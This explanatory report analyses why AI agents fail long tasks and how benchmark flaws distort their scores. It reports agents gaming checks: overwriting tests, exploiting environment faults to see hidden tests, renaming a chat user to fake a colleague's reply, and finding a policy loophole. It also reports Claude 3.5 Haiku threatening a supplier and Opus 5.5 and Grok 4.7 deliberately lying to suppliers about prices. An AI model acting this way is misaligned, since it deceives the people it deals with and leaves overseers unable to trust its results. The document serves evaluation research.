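- The agent loses or misuses what is in its memory. It may forget a fact it needs later, or old text in its prompt may mislead it. The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, where the history far outgrows the context window.
- A few decisions are too hard. The agent can handle most steps, but a longer task is more likely to include one that it can't. In TheAgentCompany, a single pop-up window could keep an agent from the files it needed.

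The remedy depends on why the agent fails. Checking every step would catch small mistakes, for example, but wouldn't recover a supplier's price that the agent has lost.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, that an error at one step doesn't affect the next, and that any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has this chance of completing 100 of them:

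0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same arithmetic can also be encouraging. The number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s is:

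H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy on each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends the number to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps contain an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

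Agents in Vending-Bench 2 probably recover from most of their errors. A simulated year takes at least 3,000 messages. If 1% of those messages contained an error that ended the business, almost no run would last the year, but newer models always complete it.

The calculation is the same for small errors and for derailment. If each step carries a 1% risk of a misreading that ruins the run, the chance of getting through 100 steps is still 37%. But an agent that makes occasional small errors continues to get about 99% of its steps right, while a derailed agent does little useful work afterward.

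### Failures cluster on certain tasks

GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench's retail tasks must have clustered on certain tasks. Yao and colleagues found that it succeeded in 61.2% of runs and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. With an equal chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. This rules out the simplest form of the argument, which assumes that every task is equally risky.

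This doesn't yet refute the idea that small errors add up, because the tasks differ in length. An agent with the same accuracy at every step would do better on short tasks, and its failures would cluster on the long ones. But the differences in length would have to be implausibly large. The narrowest range of success rates that fits both figures has about half the tasks at 92% and the other half at 31%. If every step were equally risky, the harder half would need about 14 times as many steps:

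ln(0.31) / ln(0.92) ≈ 14

τ-bench stopped runs after 30 agent actions, so the easier tasks would have to take only about two actions each. That is too few to identify a customer, look up an order and change it. Some steps must have been much riskier than others, such as remembering to collect every item before using the exchange tool.

This test shows which tasks an agent fails, but not when in a run it goes wrong. An agent might fail the same task repeatedly because the task includes a decision that is too hard for it, or because the same event leads it into error each time.

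### How one error leads to another

To test whether errors affect later steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "river" for −30, the total would go from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

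In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that had to answer without reasoning first, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. So the fall wasn't just caused by earlier errors carrying forward.

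Accuracy was likely falling because the history was getting longer, because it contained more of the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, the models were less accurate in later turns than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

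Sinha and colleagues found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its history already contains mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. The effect contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, and it could explain why derailed agents rarely recover. In Vending-Bench, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats to its supplier grew more extreme with each email.

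Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their training rewarded correct results rather than likely text. The experiment also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh.

That is encouraging for newer agents, since most leading models now reason before they answer, but it may not apply to more complicated work. OpenAI's o3-mini also reasons this way, and in its worst Vending-Bench run it kept writing out the names of tools instead of calling them. Backlund and Petersson didn't test why, but the model seems to have been copying its own mistake.

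Showing a model only its most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest figure. A vending agent with such a short history could no longer see its old mistakes, but it could also lose a supplier's terms. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers was less reliable. Rechecking used up the context window faster, and some models made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

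Sinha and colleagues also had a Gemma3 model answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. This should have removed most random errors, but it helped only slightly. The model must often have repeated the same mistake across attempts, which suggests that some steps were harder for it than others even in this simple task.

Failed runs on realistic tasks show some evidence of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's published explanations of failures in GAIA, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and WebShop (simulated online shopping) for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These shares depend on subjective judgments, and an agent can also repeat an action because it doesn't know what else to try.

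### Success and human time

None of the four benchmarks covers a wide enough range of lengths to show exactly how success declines. METR's tasks do, though most of them are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, experts first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

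P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is 50% when t equals h, the agent's 50% time horizon.

The length of task that the best models can complete, called their time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026.

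The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results in his 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success is then:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord's model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, so its time horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a five-hour horizon would complete half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of fifteen-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 1 hour 36 minutes or less. Ord found that people's success declined more slowly with task length than the model implies, perhaps because they were better at correcting earlier failures.

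Later analysis suggests that the failure rate isn't constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming a simple relationship between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Under Ord's model, an agent that completed 90% of the two-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of the 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

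GPT-5's results also show the clustering found in τ-bench. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate, its chance of success on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%, so it would have succeeded in all six attempts on at most about 7% of them. Ord's model might still describe the average across many tasks, but it doesn't describe GPT-5's results on individual ones.

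The two curves differ most on tasks much longer than an agent's horizon. At ten times the horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 0.1%, while METR's gives 9% if b is 1. Very long tasks would be the best test, but METR has had few of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours from this set was unreliable. The November update includes longer tasks.

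Human times are also uncertain, because METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

Agents can also cheat by exploiting faults in the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did this when METR (2026) tested it in June, for instance to get information about hidden tests. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

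Even perfect data of this kind wouldn't show why longer tasks fail more often. A person may need ten hours because the task has many simple steps or because it contains one very difficult problem. METR's long tasks are ones like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Longer tasks in METR's sense therefore demand more memory and harder decisions as well as more steps.

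### More reasoning and less profit

Claude Opus 4.8 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 at Max reasoning effort than at High when Andon Labs tested both settings in May 2026. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the Max setting used about five times as many reasoning tokens and led to more than twice as many compactions, in which the harness shortens the history. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning filled the context window sooner, so the agent lost information more often.

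The agent's notes are consistent with this. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". It may have forgotten what it had written, or it may just have organised its notes badly.

GPT-5 probably had a similar problem in TheAgentCompany, where it repeated work after the harness discarded its reasoning.

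Compaction can't explain all of Opus 4.8's poor results. At High effort, it used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max but still earned less. Opus 4.8 also paid fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its vending machine mostly empty. Forgetting might contribute to some of these mistakes, but many look like poor judgment.

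The comparison between High and Max also changes two things at once, the amount of reasoning and the number of compactions. Longer reasoning might itself lead to worse decisions, for example by talking the agent into an elaborate pricing strategy. A better experiment would vary the two separately:

| | Few compactions | Many compactions |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | The normal High setting | High with a smaller context limit |
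| Max effort | Max with a larger context limit | The normal Max setting |

Agents should earn less in both conditions with many compactions if forgetting is the cause, and in both Max conditions if the extra reasoning is the cause. Each condition would need more than the usual five runs, because final balances often vary by $1,000 or more. Researchers could also look for direct signs of forgetting, such as an agent that finds a cheap supplier and, just after a compaction, goes back to an expensive one.

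In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory, which is apparently the opposite result. Both results could be right, because a longer history contains more useful facts but also more distractions and old mistakes, and Opus 4.8 is probably much better than GPT-4o mini at telling the useful facts from the rest.

### Which explanation fits which benchmark

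Hard decisions best explain the failures in τ-bench, since its runs are short and differences in length can't fully account for how much the failures cluster. This explanation also fits TheAgentCompany, where agents often got stuck on a file they couldn't open rather than making a long series of small mistakes.

TravelPlanner's results support the idea that errors accumulate, but not that every step is equally risky. GPT-4 Turbo's plans met all eight commonsense constraints about as often as would be expected if each constraint failed independently, but the minimum-stay rule accounted for many of the failures. Without that rule, the predicted share of plans that pass rises from about 12% to about 37%. Agents also lost or invented details when they had to search for information themselves.

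The first Vending-Bench is the clearest case of derailment. Its agents could do the work, but many stopped after misreading a delivery. When an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with when its sales ended, but this doesn't rule out forgetting as a further cause. In Vending-Bench 2, newer models rarely break down this way. Forgetting, poor bargaining and misplaced trust in suppliers may reduce their profits.

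To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need to restart failed runs from a saved point just before things went wrong. They could then make one change at a time and let the agent continue:

- If the agent usually succeeds on a second attempt with nothing changed, the original error was a random slip.
- If it succeeds only when researchers remove an earlier mistake from its history, that mistake had derailed it.
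- If it succeeds when they restore a fact that had dropped out of its prompt, it had forgotten something it needed.
- If it keeps failing even with a clean history and all the necessary facts, the decision is too hard for it.

Each restart would need several attempts, since an agent can succeed or fail by luck. τ-bench would be a good place to begin, because its database is easy to restore and its runs are short. Vending-Bench 2 would be harder to use, because forgetting a price or making a bad deal may not affect the agent's balance until weeks later in the simulation.

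## How much failure comes from the benchmark itself

Researchers need reliable grading to study why agents fail. A grader can fail an agent that did the right thing, or pass one that did nothing useful. Some critics think these errors are common enough to make many published scores misleading.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used agent benchmarks, including τ-bench. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the skill being tested, or couldn't complete even with it. In seven, the grader could mark a result incorrectly. These flaws could raise or lower scores. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could get a perfect score by overwriting the tests. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered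 one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

The four benchmark teams would reply that careful design and later repairs keep such errors small. Yao and colleagues ran every τ-bench retail task more than 40 times while refining it, and traced only 4 of 40 failed runs to the instructions given to the simulated customer. Xu and colleagues host the websites of TheAgentCompany's simulated firm themselves, so outside changes can't break tasks as they did in OSWorld. Xie and colleagues kept only TravelPlanner requests for which a person had written a plan that passed the grader. These precautions prevented some kinds of error better than others.

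### Mistakes in the answer key

Yao and colleagues read failed runs only from the retail domain, and the airline tasks turned out to be in much worse shape. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, rechecked all 165 τ-bench tasks at Amazon. They found that errors in the expected answers had limited any agent that followed the rules to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. These are some of the errors:

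- A retail customer wants to exchange an item. The answer key exchanges it for the identical item, which the policy forbids.
- An airline customer has had a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key issues a $150 certificate.
- An agent has to split a group booking into separate reservations. The answer key gives two of the passengers the wrong first names.
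- A customer is rebooking a trip for three people, and the agent could correctly enter 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. The answer key accepts only 0.

The certificate task is worse than an impossible one because an agent that ignores the policy can pass it while an agent that obeys the policy fails.

Cuadron and colleagues also count 31 of the 50 airline customer briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs as lacking necessary detail. In one case, the customer is supposed to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

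Zhu and colleagues missed the mistakes in τ-bench's answer key. Their checklist gave the benchmark full marks for verifying its answers because Yao and colleagues' paper describes a manual check. Finding the mistakes required rereading the tasks one by one, which someone did five months later.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, wrote fuller briefs and ran three models on both versions. These are the average success rates over three runs:

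| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

In the airline domain, GPT-5 went from last place to first, so the original tasks had hidden real differences between the models as well as lowering their scores.

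Removing errors doesn't explain the whole increase. If about 30% of the airline tasks had been impossible, repairing them could add at most about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained 33.6. The fuller briefs probably helped too, and they may have made the tasks easier than serving real customers, who often leave out details.

The Princeton University group that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) removed the 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so the agent can't do what the customer asks.

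### Old and new scores

Sierra adopted many of these corrections in τ³-bench. It lists more than 75 task fixes in the project's code repository, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, repair impossible requirements and add missing fallback instructions. In its announcement, Sierra credits outside audits, especially Amazon's, and several fixes from Anthropic. The announcement doesn't compare scores before and after the fixes, so Cuadron and colleagues' results are the best available guide to how much the fixes change scores.

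The faulty tasks are still available. Future AGI, a company that writes about agent testing, reports that the original 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks "are not updated" and directs users to the newer version. Scores from the old files aren't comparable with scores from τ³-bench, even though both may appear under the name τ-bench.

GPT-5's airline scores vary widely. On the original tasks, Cuadron and colleagues measured 45.3%, and HAL's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 48%. The τ²-bench leaderboard lists 62.5%, and Cuadron and colleagues measured 78.9% on their corrected tasks. The simulated customers and other settings also differed, so the tasks don't account for the whole range.

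Scores are more stable when the tasks stay the same. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks rebuilt for a UK government testing tool, ran GPT-5 on its own version of τ²-bench. GPT-5 scored 58.0% in airline, 82.5% in retail and 93.9% in telecom, compared with 62.5%, 81.6% and 95.8% on the official leaderboard. The largest difference, 4.5 points in airline, is smaller than that result's standard error of 7.1 points. This is one point in the benchmark's favor, since another team was able to rebuild it and get much the same result.

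### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

Even when the tasks are correct, the simulated customer can be unrealistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people play the customers in τ-bench. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, with the same agent (built on GPT-5.2) and the same grader. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

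The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people as customers. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode".

In one example, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing him typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, the agent asked again, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, mentioned that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in about 15% of theirs.

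Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller average difference between simulated and human customers. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play retail customers, with GPT-4o as the agent. To vary the difficulty, they first ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, 18 in all. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%.

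The errors on some tasks are larger than the average. On tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of runs with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, its success rate with Americans was 39.0%.

Luck could explain part of the improvement on the hardest tasks. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on a task, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time:

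0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The agent would probably have passed some of the tasks in the hardest group occasionally with any customer. Luck is a less likely reason for the fall from 60% to 39%, because the group that fell wasn't at an extreme. But each group has only three tasks, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

Simulated customers also can't show which people an agent serves badly. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of runs with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but one of those groups had only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

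### Who made the mistake?

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

By this count, simulated customers caused 40% of the failures. Yao and colleagues had blamed the customer's side for only 10%, but they counted a run as the agent's failure even when the customer had gone along with its mistake. Seshadri and colleagues' figure fits better with a later estimate by the τ²-bench team. In their main test, GPT-4o failed about 32% of retail runs. If simulated customers caused 40% of those failures, they caused about 13% of all runs to fail, close to the 12% that Barres and colleagues reported. The comparison is rough because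 the 45 conversations came from a different mix of tasks.

The rate varies with the setting. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues blamed the agent for most of the failed calls.

People playing customers caused even more of the failures than simulated customers did, which complicates the claim that simulated customers make the test too easy. The participants were following instructions for an imaginary purchase, and if one forgot a request or chose the wrong item, the final database was wrong and the agent failed. Real customers can be vague or change their minds, but they are less likely to forget what they came for. Some of the 14-point gap in Zhou and colleagues' study may therefore come from participants' mistakes. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which the person hadn't followed the instructions, but the screening was imperfect.

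The model that plays the simulated customer also affects the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a retail success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of that size could easily determine which of two agents ranks higher when they are tested with different simulated customers.

Telling a simulated user to act more human can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. It became less polite, as they wanted, but also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do. Its score on their 100-point index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. People compared with one another score 92.7.

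Another approach is to train a model on messages from real users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that such models make assistants look considerably weaker and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a simulated customer can also make a test harder by being confused. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, lowered the agent's success rate in their tests, but it scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

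There seems to be no comparable study of the colleagues in TheAgentCompany or the suppliers in Vending-Bench. Such mistakes do occur, as when the colleague described the human resources manager as a frontend developer, but that example doesn't show how often they change a result.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that ended every τ-bench conversation immediately, without looking anything up or helping the customer. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' original results.

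The idle agent passes because the correct final database is the same as the starting one when the policy forbids what the customer wants. If the task also doesn't require the agent to give any information, the grader has nothing else to check, and the agent gets full reward.

Requiring an agent to succeed every time doesn't help. The idle agent passes the same tasks in every run, so it scores 38% on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, for any k. GPT-4o's airline score was just over half that, 20.0%, when it had to succeed in all four runs, according to the table that Yao and colleagues published with their code.

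Zhu and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of 38%. It is better to treat 38%, the idle agent's score, as the bottom of the scale than to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. An agent that scores 69% is then halfway between doing nothing and getting everything right. Subtracting 38 points would ignore that a good agent passes these tasks by handling them correctly, and that an agent fails them if it grants a forbidden refund. GPT-4o scored below the idle agent partly because it tried to help and sometimes changed things it shouldn't have.

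The check on the agent's messages has a similar weakness. The grader looks for required text, such as the number "4", anywhere in what the agent writes, so an agent can pass the check without giving the customer a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sends the customer the entire database would pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

TheAgentCompany's grader may have the same problem where it searches for keywords before calling a language model. A report could pass without being checked by the model, even if it used the expected words in a sentence that denied them. Using a language model for all the grading wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the grading model accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

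### When customers disagree with the grader

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also judged whether the agent had completed their task. Of the runs that τ-bench's grader failed, they considered 70.6% successful. Of the runs that it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgments were only weakly related to the grader's, at 0.168 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

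The grader wasn't necessarily wrong in those 70.6% of failed runs, because the participants couldn't see the database or the agent's policy document. A customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably be pleased, and one whose order the agent has changed incorrectly may not find out until the parcel arrives. The grader is meant to catch such errors. But the study used the old tasks, with their known mistakes, so in some of these runs the customer was probably right to disagree with the answer key.

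The grader's results matched customers' judgments more often for refusals. When customers said the agent had clearly explained why the policy prevented it from helping, the run earned full reward 81% of the time. But an agent can earn the same reward without explaining anything.

Language models' ratings were a poor substitute for the customers' own. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and rated customers as much more willing to use it again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

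Vending-Bench avoids most of these disputes because its score is an amount of money, which a program can count exactly. It has no answer key that could contain errors, but an agent could still earn money by exploiting a flaw in the simulation.

### The same model in a different harness

A poor harness can make a capable model fail. GPT-4o completed 15 of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks in the OpenHands harness but only 7 in the other, OWL.

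Tools also affect the results, since agents in TheMCPCompany did better with purpose-built tools than with a browser. Whether the browser failures were the benchmark's fault depends on what the reader wants to know. They are relevant to a company whose staff work in a browser, because its agents would face the same pop-ups, but a company that can connect an agent directly to its files and databases would learn more from the results with tools.

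HAL's leaderboard for the original airline tasks has similar differences. It lists o4-mini at high reasoning effort twice, at 56% and 18%, and GPT-4.1 twice, at 36% and 16%. The two entries for each model probably come from different harnesses. Each entry is a single run of 50 tasks, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 38-point gap.

Faulty tasks can also give a false picture of which harness is better. Cuadron and colleagues built one that asks the customer to confirm before every change to the database, reminds the model of the relevant rules and removes old material from its prompt. The table gives airline success rates with the ordinary harness and with theirs:

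| | Original tasks | Gain | Corrected tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% | 17.3 points | 78.9% → 82.0% | 3.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% | 14.0 points | 58.5% → 78.2% | 19.7 points |

The new harness appears to help GPT-5 slightly more than Qwen3 on the original tasks, but on the corrected tasks it helps Qwen3 a great deal and GPT-5 very little. A developer who had only the original results might add the extra confirmations to a GPT-5 agent and annoy customers for almost no benefit.

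### Leaked answers

In December 2025, HAL removed all the results of one τ-bench agent from its leaderboard. The agent's "few-shot" harness showed the model a few worked examples before each task, but the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. A model that has just read the solution to a task can copy the tool calls without working out what the customer needs or what the policy allows.

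HAL could fix this by dropping the agent, because the leak was in a file that anyone could inspect. It is harder to tell whether a model read the answers during training. τ-bench's tasks and answer key have been public since June 2024, and Zhu and colleagues note that its paper describes no measures against this. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out a month before the benchmark. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and success rates rose, they couldn't tell whether it was better at the role or had already seen the tasks.

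The old mistakes in the answer key could help show whether a model has learned from it. An agent that follows the policy everywhere else but issues the forbidden $150 certificate may have learned that answer from the key. One such case would prove little, since agents also break rules without having seen the key, but if a model reproduced many of the key's errors, the pattern would be hard to explain in any other way.

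### What to check before trusting a score

- **The version of the tasks.** Compare scores only if they come from the same version, and treat airline results from the original τ-bench files with particular caution.
- **The score for doing nothing.** If the benchmark's authors don't report it, anyone with the code can usually measure it cheaply.
- **The simulated people.** Find out which model played them and whether the ranking of agents stays the same with another model. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people.
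- **The runs themselves.** Someone should have read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, because an undeserved pass rarely attracts attention.
- **The harness.** Two models tested in different harnesses may differ only in their tools or memory.
- **Access to the answers.** Check whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended, and whether the harness includes worked examples.
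- **The number of tasks and runs.** In a single run of 50 tasks, one faulty task changes the score by two percentage points.

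## Whether rule-breaking and deception count as failure

Different benchmarks can correctly give the same conduct different marks. Suppose an agent owes a customer a refund, promises to pay it and never does. In τ-bench, the run fails because the correct final database contains the refund. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent scores slightly higher because it ends the year with more money. In TheAgentCompany, the result would depend on whether the task had a checkpoint for the refund.

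None of these graders checks honesty directly. τ-bench compares databases and looks for required information, so an agent that correctly refuses a request but gives the customer a false reason can still pass. In Vending-Bench 2, a lie to a supplier affects the score only through the price the agent pays. Andon Labs reads the agents' reasoning, notes and emails to find out how they behave, and reports the findings separately from the scores.

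### The renamed colleague

One agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the colleague it needed on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to that person's name. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself", a fake shortcut that skipped the hard part of the task.

Such a trick would earn points if the checkpoint tested only for a message to someone with the right name, but not if it tested for information that only the real colleague could have supplied.

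The scoring formula also has no deductions, so an agent doesn't lose points for damage that no checkpoint covers. At a real company, the renamed employee would appear in the chat system as somebody else, and colleagues might send them confidential messages meant for that other person.

### A way around the airline's rule

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes a τ²-bench run in which the agent helped a customer but received a failing grade. The distressed customer wanted to fly two days later but had a basic economy ticket, which passengers can't change. The correct response in the benchmark was to refuse.

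The policy lets passengers change cabins on any ticket and change flights on any ticket except basic economy. Opus 4.5's solution was to upgrade the customer first and then change his flights, which would cost him more. The answer key didn't include this solution, so the run was scored as a failure.

There is a reasonable case for the grader's decision. The airline evidently wants basic economy passengers to keep the flights they booked, and an employee who understood that wouldn't look for a way around it. Anthropic's own safety documentation, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the behaviour "loophole exploitation". The model sometimes considered moving the customer back to basic economy after changing the flights, which would have left him with a changed basic economy booking, exactly what the rule was meant to prevent. A company deciding whether to trust an agent to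 follow its rules would want to know about this.

On the other hand, the policy explicitly permitted each step, and a customer who keeps the upgrade has paid for a more flexible ticket. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate. According to passages thezvi quotes, the model also stopped using the loophole when the policy stated its aim of preventing every route to a change. This suggests the model was trying to follow the rules as written and that the original wording was unclear.

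τ-bench itself sometimes rewards a similar workaround, such as cancelling and rebooking a basic economy ticket that is less than a day old. An agent has to infer from the text which indirect routes the airline accepts.

The answer key sometimes conflicts with the policy. To pass some of the airline tasks that the Princeton group removed, an agent had to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling.

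Opus 4.5's failing mark shows that it didn't do what the benchmark's designers intended, but is weak evidence that it disobeyed its instructions. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model's behaviour as creative, though it acknowledges that finding a way around intended limits could, in other settings, count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a rule or goal in a way its author didn't want.

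### Telling a lie from a mistake

Vending agents quote many prices over a simulated year, and they misremember some of them. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met the second condition on day 200 of one run. After its distributor closed, it sent a new supplier a list of prices it claimed to have been paying, each 78–80% of the real price. For example, it listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95 when it had been paying about $1.20. The model calculated the false figures in its reasoning. It also claimed that the old distributor had supplied it for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

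Opus 5.5 met the first condition in the run where it got its soda for $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, only 13 steps after paying its own supplier $1.35. It had earlier asked its own supplier for the $1.00 price, without success. Grok 4.7 did much the same. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to lower its price to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45.

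The rule can miss some lies when compaction has removed the true price from the agent's history, because a false price then counts only if the agent's reasoning shows that it intended to deceive. The rule could also count some honest mistakes as lies, because a model can misread a number in its prompt, as GPT-4o sometimes did in τ-bench. But random mistakes wouldn't lower a whole list of prices by about a fifth, so Opus 5.5's list is a clear case of lying.

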